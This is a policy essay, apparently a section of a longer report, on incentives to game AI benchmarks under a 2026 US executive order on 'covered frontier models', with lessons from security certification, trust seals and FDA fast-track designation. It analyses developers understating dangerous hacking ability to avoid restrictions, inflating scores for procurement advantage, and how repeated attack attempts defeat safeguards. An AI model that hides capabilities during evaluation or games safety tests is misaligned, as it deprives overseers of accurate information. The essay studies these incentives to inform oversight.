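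Suppose half of a benchmark is mathematics and half is law, and a company's model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in law, for a total of 70. If the company persuades the designers to raise the share of mathematics to 60%, its total rises to 72. A rival with the opposite strengths falls from 70 to 68. If persuading the designers costs 5, it is worthwhile when each point brings in 10 but not when each point brings in 1.

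The prediction is plausible, but it depends on some assumptions, including one about the reward for an extra point, which isn't the same as the total stake. If a billion-dollar contract requires a score of 50, two more points would win the contract for a developer at 49 but gain nothing for one at 90. Higher stakes would then increase lobbying mainly among developers near the threshold.

Esposito and Zhang also treat λ as fixed, but designers may become more careful as more depends on their test. Arena tightened its rules after Llama 4, when critics and journalists were watching it. Rivals may also push in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out, but not if they all want the same thing, such as a test that makes the whole industry's products look good. In the model's equation, the weights affect the score only through the benchmark's overall accuracy, so the direct link in the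 mathematics-and-law example is a natural but additional assumption.

Esposito and Zhang don't test the prediction about influence. In their data on more than 1,000 professionals who do evaluation work for AI companies, people who can do the hardest tasks are paid more, which supports their separate argument that good questions are expensive to write. Testing the prediction would take evidence of how developers' lobbying changed after a government or large buyer began to rely on a benchmark.

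When a high score on a test of dangerous abilities triggers restrictions, a developer that wanted to avoid them would instead gain by giving more weight to questions that its model can't answer.

### Why overclaimed safety is harder to discover

Users noticed the gap between the two versions of Llama 4 by talking to the public one, but safety failures may be too rare for a customer to notice. Suppose a developer says its model never gives out confidential data, but it does so in one conversation in 10,000. A company that has 1,000 conversations with the model has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The harm may also fall on someone other than the buyer, and an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

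Most of the methods for inflating a capability score can also inflate a safety score. For example, a developer can publish the variant that happened to refuse the most harmful requests. But allowing more attempts raises a capability score and lowers a safety score, so a developer that wants to look safe would rather test each attack only once. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts looks excellent when each attack is tried once, but someone who can make 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting through.

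OpenAI, which uses evaluation results in its release decisions, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A coding benchmark that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which is bad for sales but could help keep the model below a restriction threshold.

The best-documented cases of gaming involve capability tests. This may be because developers game these tests more often, or because customers and rivals are better at catching them when they do.

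## The US "covered frontier model" label, which brings both burdens and benefits

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a high score on a hacking test can delay an AI model's release and help its developer sell to the government. The test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not get the "covered frontier model" label unless it was also good at hacking.

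### What the order sets up

The process works as follows, according to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
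3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on would count.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing that model. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

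The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't specify how long they have it before public release. Suppose a developer plans a public release on 1 March and wants its partners to have the model for two weeks first. If the government uses its full 30 days, the developer must give it the model by 16 January.

The clause that disclaims licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It provides only that "this section" of the order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence, so the government keeps its other powers, including export controls and purchasing rules. The order also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks the NSA has mislabelled its model can't rely on the order to challenge the decision.

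### From a 90-day draft to an unpublished framework

A draft from May would have given the government access for 90 days. Trump cancelled the signing hours before it was due. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly stopped the signing. Twelve days later, Trump signed the final order, which gives the government access for 30 days. Before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press found that both the draft and the final order disclaim compulsory licensing.

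If each day of delay hurts a developer equally, this change cut the harm from waiting by two-thirds. In the simple model of when developers distort scores, the range of developers that would understate their capability to avoid the wait also shrinks by two-thirds.

Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true only if the government can test a model while the developer is still finishing it. But officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Fortune (2026). While the government tests a finished model, the company loses sales and its competitors may release their own models.

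The administration finished the framework, the detailed rules for the voluntary steps, by its deadline of 1 August. Three days later, it showed the framework to selected companies at a meeting. According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia have access to the details. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October, with open questions about which models it covers and who has seen it.

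A lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy has brought out very little information. It produced 132 pages in September, but in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office also declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement in September.

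Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. It reportedly applies to closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk", but doesn't clearly define either term.

It is also unclear how much of the programme is running. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." But Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that Kosiba didn't disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Without public results, we can only infer the developers' incentives from the order's text, the leaks and how the government has treated strong models so far.

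### What the label costs and what it can bring

Tillipman separates the label from participation in the process. The label marks a risk, because it means the government considers a model capable enough at hacking to need special handling. Participation works more like a credential, because the developer can tell buyers that the government has evaluated its model.

| | What it may cost the developer | What it may bring |
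|---|---|---|
| **The label** | Scrutiny, and pressure to limit the release | Interest from agencies that want strong cyber tools; distribution with CISA's help |
| **Participation** | Up to 30 days' wait; security requirements during the review | A credential with government buyers; a say in who gets the model early; advance notice of whether it counts |

The security requirements could be expensive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework calls for high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access during the review. If those limits apply to the developer's own researchers, they could slow work on its next model as well as delaying sales of this one.

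Events in June show how much pressure the government can put on the developer of a strong model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the dates. Export controls on Anthropic's models began on 12 June, and OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted release "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one. These events came before the framework existed, so they can't show what burdens the label itself imposes.

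For some developers, the extra burden would be small. Anthropic had already chosen to delay the public release of its first Mythos model and share it with about 150 organisations working on cyber defence. A company that would do this anyway gives up little by letting the government help choose the early users, and those users may become customers.

On the benefit side, the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Under this wording, a tool doesn't need the label to be included, and having the label doesn't guarantee inclusion. The order also directs officials to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects software flaws, but it doesn't mention the label there.

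Advance notice is also useful. Without it, a company that had joined the framework could underestimate its own model, release it and break its commitment by accident, as heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out.

### The testing centre that came first

The credential builds on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI and its predecessor have had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

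According to NIST (2026), developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Removing or reducing safeguards makes it harder to understate a model's capabilities, because a model that refuses to help with hacking can look as though it doesn't know how.

CAISI's work is also linked to government purchasing. In March 2026, it signed a memorandum with GSA to support evaluation on USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes USAi as a "centralized procurement toolbox", and GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and with more confidence. The memorandum puts the people who test models in regular contact with the people who buy them, though it doesn't make a good test result a condition of any sale.

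A credential for participating in an evaluation doesn't reveal the result. A developer could advertise that the government had evaluated its model whether the model's safeguards were good or poor, and a hurried buyer might take that as approval. This overclaiming would be hard to expose while the assessments remain secret.

### Which way each developer would shade its score

The NSA decides which models get the label, so a developer can't just report a score that suits it. But the developer can still influence the result through which version it submits, how much it helps testers elicit the model's capabilities, and whether it removes the model's safeguards. The reported request for launch-ready models would make it harder to submit an early, weaker version.

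The result a developer prefers depends on its customers. In the table, which uses invented figures, participation lowers every developer's payoff by 1, and the label lowers it by another 5 through delay and scrutiny. Participation adds 6 for a company that sells to the government, whatever the result. The label adds 8 in extra sales for a seller of cyber tools and 3 for a seller of office chatbots.

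| Developer | Participates, no label | Participates, gets the label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sells cyber tools to the government | 5 | 8 |
| Sells office chatbots to the government | 5 | 3 |
| Has no government business | −1 | −6 |

A company selling cyber tools would nudge its score upwards. OpenAI acted like a seller in April, when it was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign government offices while the White House was still negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos, Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

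The seller of office chatbots also wants to participate, but would rather score just under the threshold to get the credential without the 30-day wait. So a developer won't necessarily want a high score just because it is a federal supplier.

A developer that does no business with the government would not seek the label. It would still prefer a low score, because the NSA can label its model anyway and the label may attract pressure. It might say little about the model's hacking skills or offer them only to approved users. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was hiding those skills or being sensibly cautious, since restricting hacking tools to people with a good reason to use them is also a safety measure.

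Developers of open-weight models currently have no reason to distort their scores because of the label, since the framework reportedly excludes them. The White House told companies about the exclusion on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted US open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). These developers benefit from advertising their models' abilities to attract users. But they can't get the label, and that would hurt them if agencies began to favour reviewed models.

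Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. An open-weight developer that expects the extension has a reason to play down its model's hacking ability now, because an alarming result would strengthen the case for including the model.

The exclusion also lets a closed developer avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, and the leaked framework reportedly states that it doesn't restrict open models after release. Few companies that make their money by selling access would give away their best model to save a month. But if one did, the public would be worse off than if the company had gamed the test, because attackers could download the model and remove its safeguards.

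### How purchasing could make the process compulsory

Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, argues that the government can make the voluntary process compulsory for its suppliers without a licensing law. The argument has five premises:

1. The leading developers want federal business and have seen what it costs to defy the government.
2. Agencies can't assess a model's hacking ability themselves, so they will rely on a central assessment.
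3. Agencies can prefer or require participation in that assessment through ordinary purchasing decisions.
4. Such preferences tend to harden into requirements.
5. Contractors pass those requirements on to their own suppliers.

If all five hold, a developer that wants to sell to the government, or to many of its contractors, will have to participate.

The main evidence for the first premise is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. After the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the administration ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court has temporarily blocked both measures. Within days of the executive order, OpenAI said it would comply. Tillipman acknowledges that companies had other reasons to agree, including the chance to help write the terms and prevent something stricter.

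Yet the dispute also shows that the government has limited power over a developer it needs. Despite the dispute, the NSA has been using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cites. A developer with an outstanding model may be able to refuse more than its weaker competitors can.

The second premise is easy to accept, because few purchasing offices have the staff, secure equipment or classified information to test a frontier model. CAISI's memorandum with GSA is an early sign that agencies want shared testing.

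The third, making participation a condition of federal contracts, has solid legal support. Congress could require it by law, just as it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The president could have officials write it into purchasing rules. Or an individual agency could add it to the criteria for a single contract, with no public announcement. The Energy Department has already told its purchasing officers that compliance with a separate policy, on "unbiased" AI, is "material" to whether a company can win a contract and get paid. An agency could do the same with the frontier-model process, though this example doesn't show that any has.

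In a contract competition, participation might be a floor that every bidder must meet or a discriminator that improves a bidder's rating. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. If two bids are otherwise equal and only one bidder has participated, the other loses a contract it was eligible to win and will probably participate next time.

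The fourth premise is the least certain. Tillipman's main examples are FedRAMP, for cloud services, and CMMC, for defence contractors' cybersecurity. Tillipman chose them because both became requirements, so they can't show how often government preferences never do. Tillipman also notes that industry narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years.

Under the fifth premise, the pressure reaches well beyond the companies that sell directly to agencies, because a frontier model may be part of a cloud service, a resold application or a contractor's internal software. The Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a contractor that falsely certifies compliance because of a supplier's failure may face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, so it has good reason to demand assurances from its suppliers. A developer that doesn't sell to the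 government may still face these demands if its largest customers do.

The argument is convincing about what agencies can do, but less convincing about whether they will do it. Even if it is right, the result would be narrower than a licence, because a developer could still refuse and sell to the public. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the order set up "involuntary" advance approval for all frontier models. That claim is based on the government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6, not on purchasing.

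Tying government contracts to participation, but not to the result, could also make the evaluations more useful. Developers with strong models would then have a reason to submit them, which they lack when a voluntary test leads only to restrictions. They may still try to influence the score, but the government would get to test the models it most needs to see.

### Whether the benefits pay developers to build hacking ability

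If the label for dangerous hacking ability helps a developer sell its model, the government may be giving companies a financial incentive to build the dangerous ability it wants to control. Kosiba's agency wants every model it can get, and officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A national security directive issued the same month as the order also tells defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

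But this demand would exist without the label, so the relevant question is how much the label adds to it. The NSA has offensive and defensive work to do, and OpenAI was marketing its cyber model to governments before Trump signed the order.

Suppose extra training in hacking would cost a developer 8 and bring in only 5 from existing customers, so the developer wouldn't do it. If the label added 4 in government sales, net of the costs of delay and scrutiny, the training would become worthwhile. A developer that could already earn 12 from existing customers would do the training anyway, while one that could earn only 2 still wouldn't. The label therefore changes the decision only for developers that are fairly close to breaking even without it.

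The order's defenders could reply that much hacking ability is a by-product. Breaking Defense describes Mythos's potential as a hacking tool as unintended. Training a model to write and repair software will probably also make it better at finding flaws to exploit, and the market for programming tools is a far bigger reason to train it that way than a government label. This reply doesn't apply to products designed and sold for cyber work, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. A developer might also have little reason to remove hacking skills that appeared by accident if they brought in government customers.

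A second defence is that the same skills protect people. A hospital can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals find them, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate this kind of work. If the government rewarded only models that were bad at hacking, defenders would have weaker tools than attackers who used other models. This is a good argument for buying capable models, but it doesn't require a reward for crossing a threshold of offensive ability, because an agency could instead pay for flaws found and fixed.

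The benefits are also uncertain. CISA distributes covered models only "where appropriate", and a company can't demand to be included. Spending a large sum on a model's hacking ability in the hope of official favour would be risky, particularly after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market.

The label may also become too common to help any model stand out. Since Mythos appeared in April, developers have regularly released models with similar hacking skills, so nearly every leading model may end up covered. The NSA could respond by raising the threshold, but agencies that then favoured covered models would be rewarding the companies whose models were best at hacking.

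On balance, the order probably adds little to the existing incentive to build hacking ability. It would add more if agencies treated the label as a sign of quality and preferred covered models, because that would reward a higher hacking score. Preferring developers that have participated doesn't create that incentive.

### A secret test and a secret standard

Secrecy makes the benchmark itself harder to game in either direction. Tillipman criticizes other aspects of the process but accepts that companies would game the benchmark almost immediately if the government published its prompts, attack methods or detailed scoring rules.

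A secret threshold has a more complicated effect. Suppose a developer's model has a true capability of 55 and the label would cost the developer 10. If the developer knew that the threshold was 50, it would pay up to 10 to lower the model's score by just over 5 points. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, each point it takes off the score reduces the chance of the label by one in twenty, which saves it 0.5 on average. If lowering the score costs 1 per point, the developer no longer has a reason to do it.

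But if lowering the score costs only 0.25 per point, the developer lowers it all the way to 40, because it can't tell which higher scores would be safe. It then hides 15 points of capability instead of 5. A secret threshold therefore discourages distortion when the cost per point is high, but can make it worse when the cost is low.

A company also learns more about the secret threshold each time it submits a model. Suppose a developer's first two models scored 45 and 52 on its own tests, and only the second got the label. If those tests resemble the NSA's, the developer knows that the threshold lies between the two scores. Suppose its next model scores 53, and lowering the score costs 1 per point. The developer can spend 8 to bring the score down to 45 and avoid the label's burden of 10. A newcomer with the same model wouldn't know this range and would find avoiding the label too expensive.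 Large companies are likely to learn faster because they submit more models.

Companies that previewed the unpublished framework have a further advantage, because they can plan their release dates and security arrangements around its rules. A company that hasn't seen the rules may learn just before release that it needs another month. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

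The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), so classification doesn't explain this secrecy. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Cairncross has made a better case for informality, saying that regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the process. That is a reason to revise rules quickly, but the government could still publish each version.

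A developer that can't see the standard also can't show that the government applied it wrongly. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Favouritism would be hard to detect as well. The Center for American Progress worries about a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model but lets through a model from a competitor that the president's family has invested in. A company that suspected such treatment would have little evidence to take to a court or to Congress.

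Outsiders have also lost a source of information. According to Tillipman, The Wall Street Journal reported about a week after Trump signed the order that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about these reports in *CAISI Letter* (2026). Testing continues internally, but without published results, customers can't check a developer's claims against the government's findings, and smaller developers can't learn from those findings what the government considers dangerous.

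## Evidence from security certification and government procurement

The US government began tying computer sales to security tests in the 1980s, so there are four decades of evidence about how sellers respond. A buyer can use a test result as a minimum requirement for every bidder or as a discriminator, which only improves a bidder's rating.

CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking how well contractors protect sensitive information, can serve as a minimum requirement or as a competitive advantage. Since 10 November 2025, contracts that carry the CMMC clause have gone only to companies with the right CMMC status, according to Red River's *CMMC Final Rule*. Certification by an outside assessor was due to become mandatory for most contracts a year later, but the Pentagon suspended that step in July 2026. According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, certification will still be a "differentiator",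 because a cautious buyer with two similar bids may prefer the company that an outsider has checked.

When a buyer sets a minimum score as a floor, the sellers just below it are the ones mainly tempted to game the evaluation, as with any threshold, and scoring above it earns no further reward. If the buyer uses the score as a discriminator to choose between bids, every improvement can help a seller, as on a leaderboard.

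### The Orange Book and its missing customers

In the 1970s, US military agencies wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without secrets leaking between them. The Pentagon first paid contractors to build such systems. It then switched to publishing criteria that commercial vendors could build to, hoping that buyers would reward those that did. The criteria came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book.

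Vendors could aim for any of six classes. In the C classes, users decide who may open their files. From B1 up, the system itself labels information by secrecy and stops programs from copying it to places where people with lower clearance could read it, which is called mandatory control. The counts below come from yearly figures in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

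| Class | Official name | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---:|
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | 4 |

A vendor needed a government sponsor before engineers at a centre within the National Security Agency would evaluate its product, and the evaluation often took two to three years, according to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*. Certified products therefore lagged well behind the rest of the market.

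The outcome of an evaluation was also hard to predict. An early draft of the criteria had named RACF, an IBM security product, as a likely C2. It got only a C1 in 1984, reportedly because it didn't guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the guarantee would slow the system down too much. Evaluators and vendors argued about what the criteria meant in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, although the Orange Book required little design documentation at those levels. Vendors hired people to write the documents, which Lipner says served to satisfy the evaluators rather than guide the vendors' own engineers.

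Nobody had guaranteed any sales in return. The centre's staff believed that mandatory controls were the right answer, that vendors would rush to build them and that customers would buy them. They called B1 "training wheels" for the more secure systems that were supposed to follow. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. That year, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because the market was too small. IBM had built a B2 system for personal computers but gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. Nextgov's *Facing the bottom line* also reports that vendors lost interest because most federal buyers were not inclined to buy the trusted products.

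Vendors discount the benefits of certification when they doubt that agencies will insist on it. If certification costs 4 and would bring in 10 of extra sales, but the vendor sees only a 30% chance that agencies will insist on it, the expected gain of 3 is less than the cost, so the vendor doesn't seek certification.

The government then made the reward more certain with a 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors had never completed more than four evaluations in a year before 1992, but they completed 17 in 1994. The policy probably contributed to the increase, although it doesn't explain all of it. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2, so agencies could hardly avoid buying an evaluated one. Very few systems were evaluated in the more demanding classes, as one would expect when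 a policy sets a minimum and offers no reward for exceeding it.

Broken promises only partly explain the weak demand. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, a system with mandatory controls was almost unusable, and commercial customers didn't want such controls either. A privilege changes what sellers do only if buyers deliver it, and they are unlikely to do so when the test rewards something they don't want. The credential that AI developers can earn under Executive Order 14409 would have the same weakness if agencies kept buying unreviewed models.

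### Laboratories that the vendor chooses and pays

An international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. FIPS 140 is a narrower US standard for cryptographic equipment, such as the devices banks use to store secret keys. Under both, the vendor picks and pays the commercial laboratory that does most of the testing.

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that a vendor will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Officials foresaw this and added two safeguards. The laboratory only writes a report, and a government body decides whether to grant the certificate. The government also licenses the laboratories and can revoke the licence of one that repeatedly does poor work.

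The three researchers knew of no case in which a government had revoked a licence, which could mean that every laboratory did good work. They also report that stricter laboratories complained of losing business because of their standards. This evidence is testimony from critics of the system, not a count of cases. An earlier critic, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* that when one evaluator refused to give vendors what they wanted, the vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator". If each of three laboratories would independently pass a weak product one time in five, a vendor willing to try all three has a 49% chance of getting it passed.

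Governments have their own reasons not to punish a laboratory. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that the French proposals were insecure and would favour French suppliers. The French wrote a security specification that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain accepted the result rather than cast doubt on a laboratory that it had licensed itself.

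Vendors can also skip the safeguards. The British banks' trade association ran a scheme in which licensed laboratories tested card-payment terminals, but no government body reviewed the reports. The association called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". Few shopkeepers would notice the difference, and some vendors ignored it in their advertising. The specification required that tampering with a terminal should cost a criminal at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues found that they could tap card details and PINs on one model, the Ingenico i3300, using a paperclip and a small hole in the case. They couldn't find out which laboratory had tested it, so nobody could have threatened that laboratory's licence.

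Even when the laboratory is honest, a vendor can narrow what it examines. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor can write its own statement of what the product is meant to do, and the evaluators check the product against that statement. Microsoft's Windows NT earned its certificate for workstations without disks, a setup few customers used. Route Fifty counted 186 certified products and found that 181 were at the lowest four of the seven assurance levels, where evaluators had to examine only the development process and the documents, not the software.

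The IBM 4758, a device for protecting banks' keys, shows that an accurate certificate can mislead buyers. It was the first product to reach the highest FIPS 140 level, with layers of mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to prevent physical tampering. But the evaluation didn't cover the software that banks ran on it, and researchers found a flaw in that software that let them extract the keys without breaching the hardware defences. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most customers hadn't realised that the certificate left the software out, and IBM did little to tell them.

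By the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers were showing that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. The countries in the scheme eventually replaced detailed review of design documents with narrow tests of specified features. This gives vendors less room to choose a flattering evaluation target, but the certificate also covers less.

### From guidance to requirement

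FedRAMP, the security programme for cloud services, had the reliable demand that the Orange Book lacked. It started as White House budget office guidance on how agencies should authorise cloud services. Tillipman writes that it quickly became a practical requirement for selling those services to agencies, and that Congress later put it into law.

CMMC took much longer. It goes back to a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors later had to apply 110 security controls and report a score for how well they did. The rule creating CMMC's three levels took effect in December 2024, and the clause making CMMC status a condition of award followed in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in effect cybersecurity compliance measures* (2026) gives the original timetable for the rest: outside certification from November 2026 and full implementation in November 2028. The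 July suspension interrupted this timetable while the Pentagon asked for comments on the scheme's future and its cost to small businesses.

Contract eligibility therefore came to depend on assessment results before independent checks were in place, and for most contracts a company can still qualify by assessing itself. Contractors are also under more pressure to report a good result. Tevora's *CMMC compliance deadlines in 2026* explains that they could once report an imperfect score and stay eligible. CMMC now expects a self-assessment to show every required control in place, so an honest contractor with a few gaps may lose business to one that hides its gaps.

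### The penalty for a false certificate

The main deterrent is the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government. A company can violate it by knowingly requesting payment under a contract without having the security controls the contract requires. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A company can be liable even if its systems were never breached, and many cases start with a whistleblower, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*.

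In June 2026, LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 over two Navy contracts. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reported that the company gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021, but government assessors gave it −170 in 2024. The lowest possible score is −203. The settlement resolves allegations only, and no court has found the company liable. Another contractor, MORSECORP, settled for $4.6 million in a case that also involved an inaccurate self-assessment, according to Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026).

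LOGZONE reported its perfect score when contractors could still report imperfect ones, so the new minimum can't have been its motive. The wrong score stood for more than two years before an auditor, not a whistleblower, found the problem.

How well such settlements deter companies depends on the odds of getting caught. If the odds were one in ten, a settlement of $507,144 would deter only companies that stood to gain less than about $56,000, by the arithmetic in the simple model of distorted scores. Legal costs and lost future contracts raise that figure, but a Navy contract can easily be worth more.

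For AI, the Act would apply more to gaming evaluations that unlock privileges than to gaming those that trigger restrictions. A developer that overstates a result to win a federal contract then bills the government, so the Act could apply. A developer that avoids a restriction by hiding a dangerous ability may never ask the government for money. The Act wouldn't apply in that case, and a regulator would need a separate penalty.

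### Whether websites with a trust seal were safer

A certificate is useful to a buyer only if good sellers are more likely to hold it than bad ones. Edelman (2009) tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* for the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices.

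Edelman compared the lists of seal holders with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check them for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
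|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were thus more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Untrustworthy sites probably held the seal more often because it is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, and because buying one cost less than behaving well.

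TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims can be true even if certified sites are worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured practices that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. But visitors who saw a seal marked "trust" probably cared about those practices too. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and out of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 it hadn't found one that required a member to change anything.

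A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few sites, that could be due to chance, and the advantage disappeared among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. Like the strict laboratories, it attracted less business than its more lenient competitor.

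### Drugs on the fast track

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants a privilege based on performance. Since 2012, a company with a drug for a serious disease has been able to apply for "breakthrough" designation if early clinical evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. With the designation, the company gets close guidance from senior officials and can submit its final application in parts, but the standard for approving the drug stays the same.

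The privilege is valuable. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022) compared designated drugs with similar ones from before and after the programme began. The four researchers, one of whom worked for the FDA, estimated that designation cut clinical development time by 23%, which would save a company more than $5 million in the last phase of trials alone. They found no increase in reported side effects per patient.

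*Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023) found mixed results on whether designated drugs worked better in small studies of the programme's first five years. The largest study it reviewed covered 355 approved uses of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2022. Breakthrough drugs extended patients' lives by a median of 4.8 months, against 3.2 months for the others. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on condition that the company later confirmed their benefit. The odds of a withdrawal were about a quarter as high for breakthrough drugs as for the rest.

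So the FDA seems to have picked better drugs on average, whereas TRUSTe's seal went disproportionately to worse websites. But these studies cover only approved drugs and leave out designated drugs that later failed their trials, so they can't show how often companies gained the designation with early results that overstated a drug's benefit. China has a similar scheme, and *Clinical Benefit, Price, and Regulatory Approval of Cancer Drugs Granted Breakthrough Therapy* found no significant difference there in how well designated and non-designated drugs worked.

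The FDA's record may be better partly because the designation speeds up the process but doesn't grant approval. A website faced no further test once it had a seal, but a company that inflates its early results still has to pass the full test later, with officials watching closely, so it gains less from the deception.

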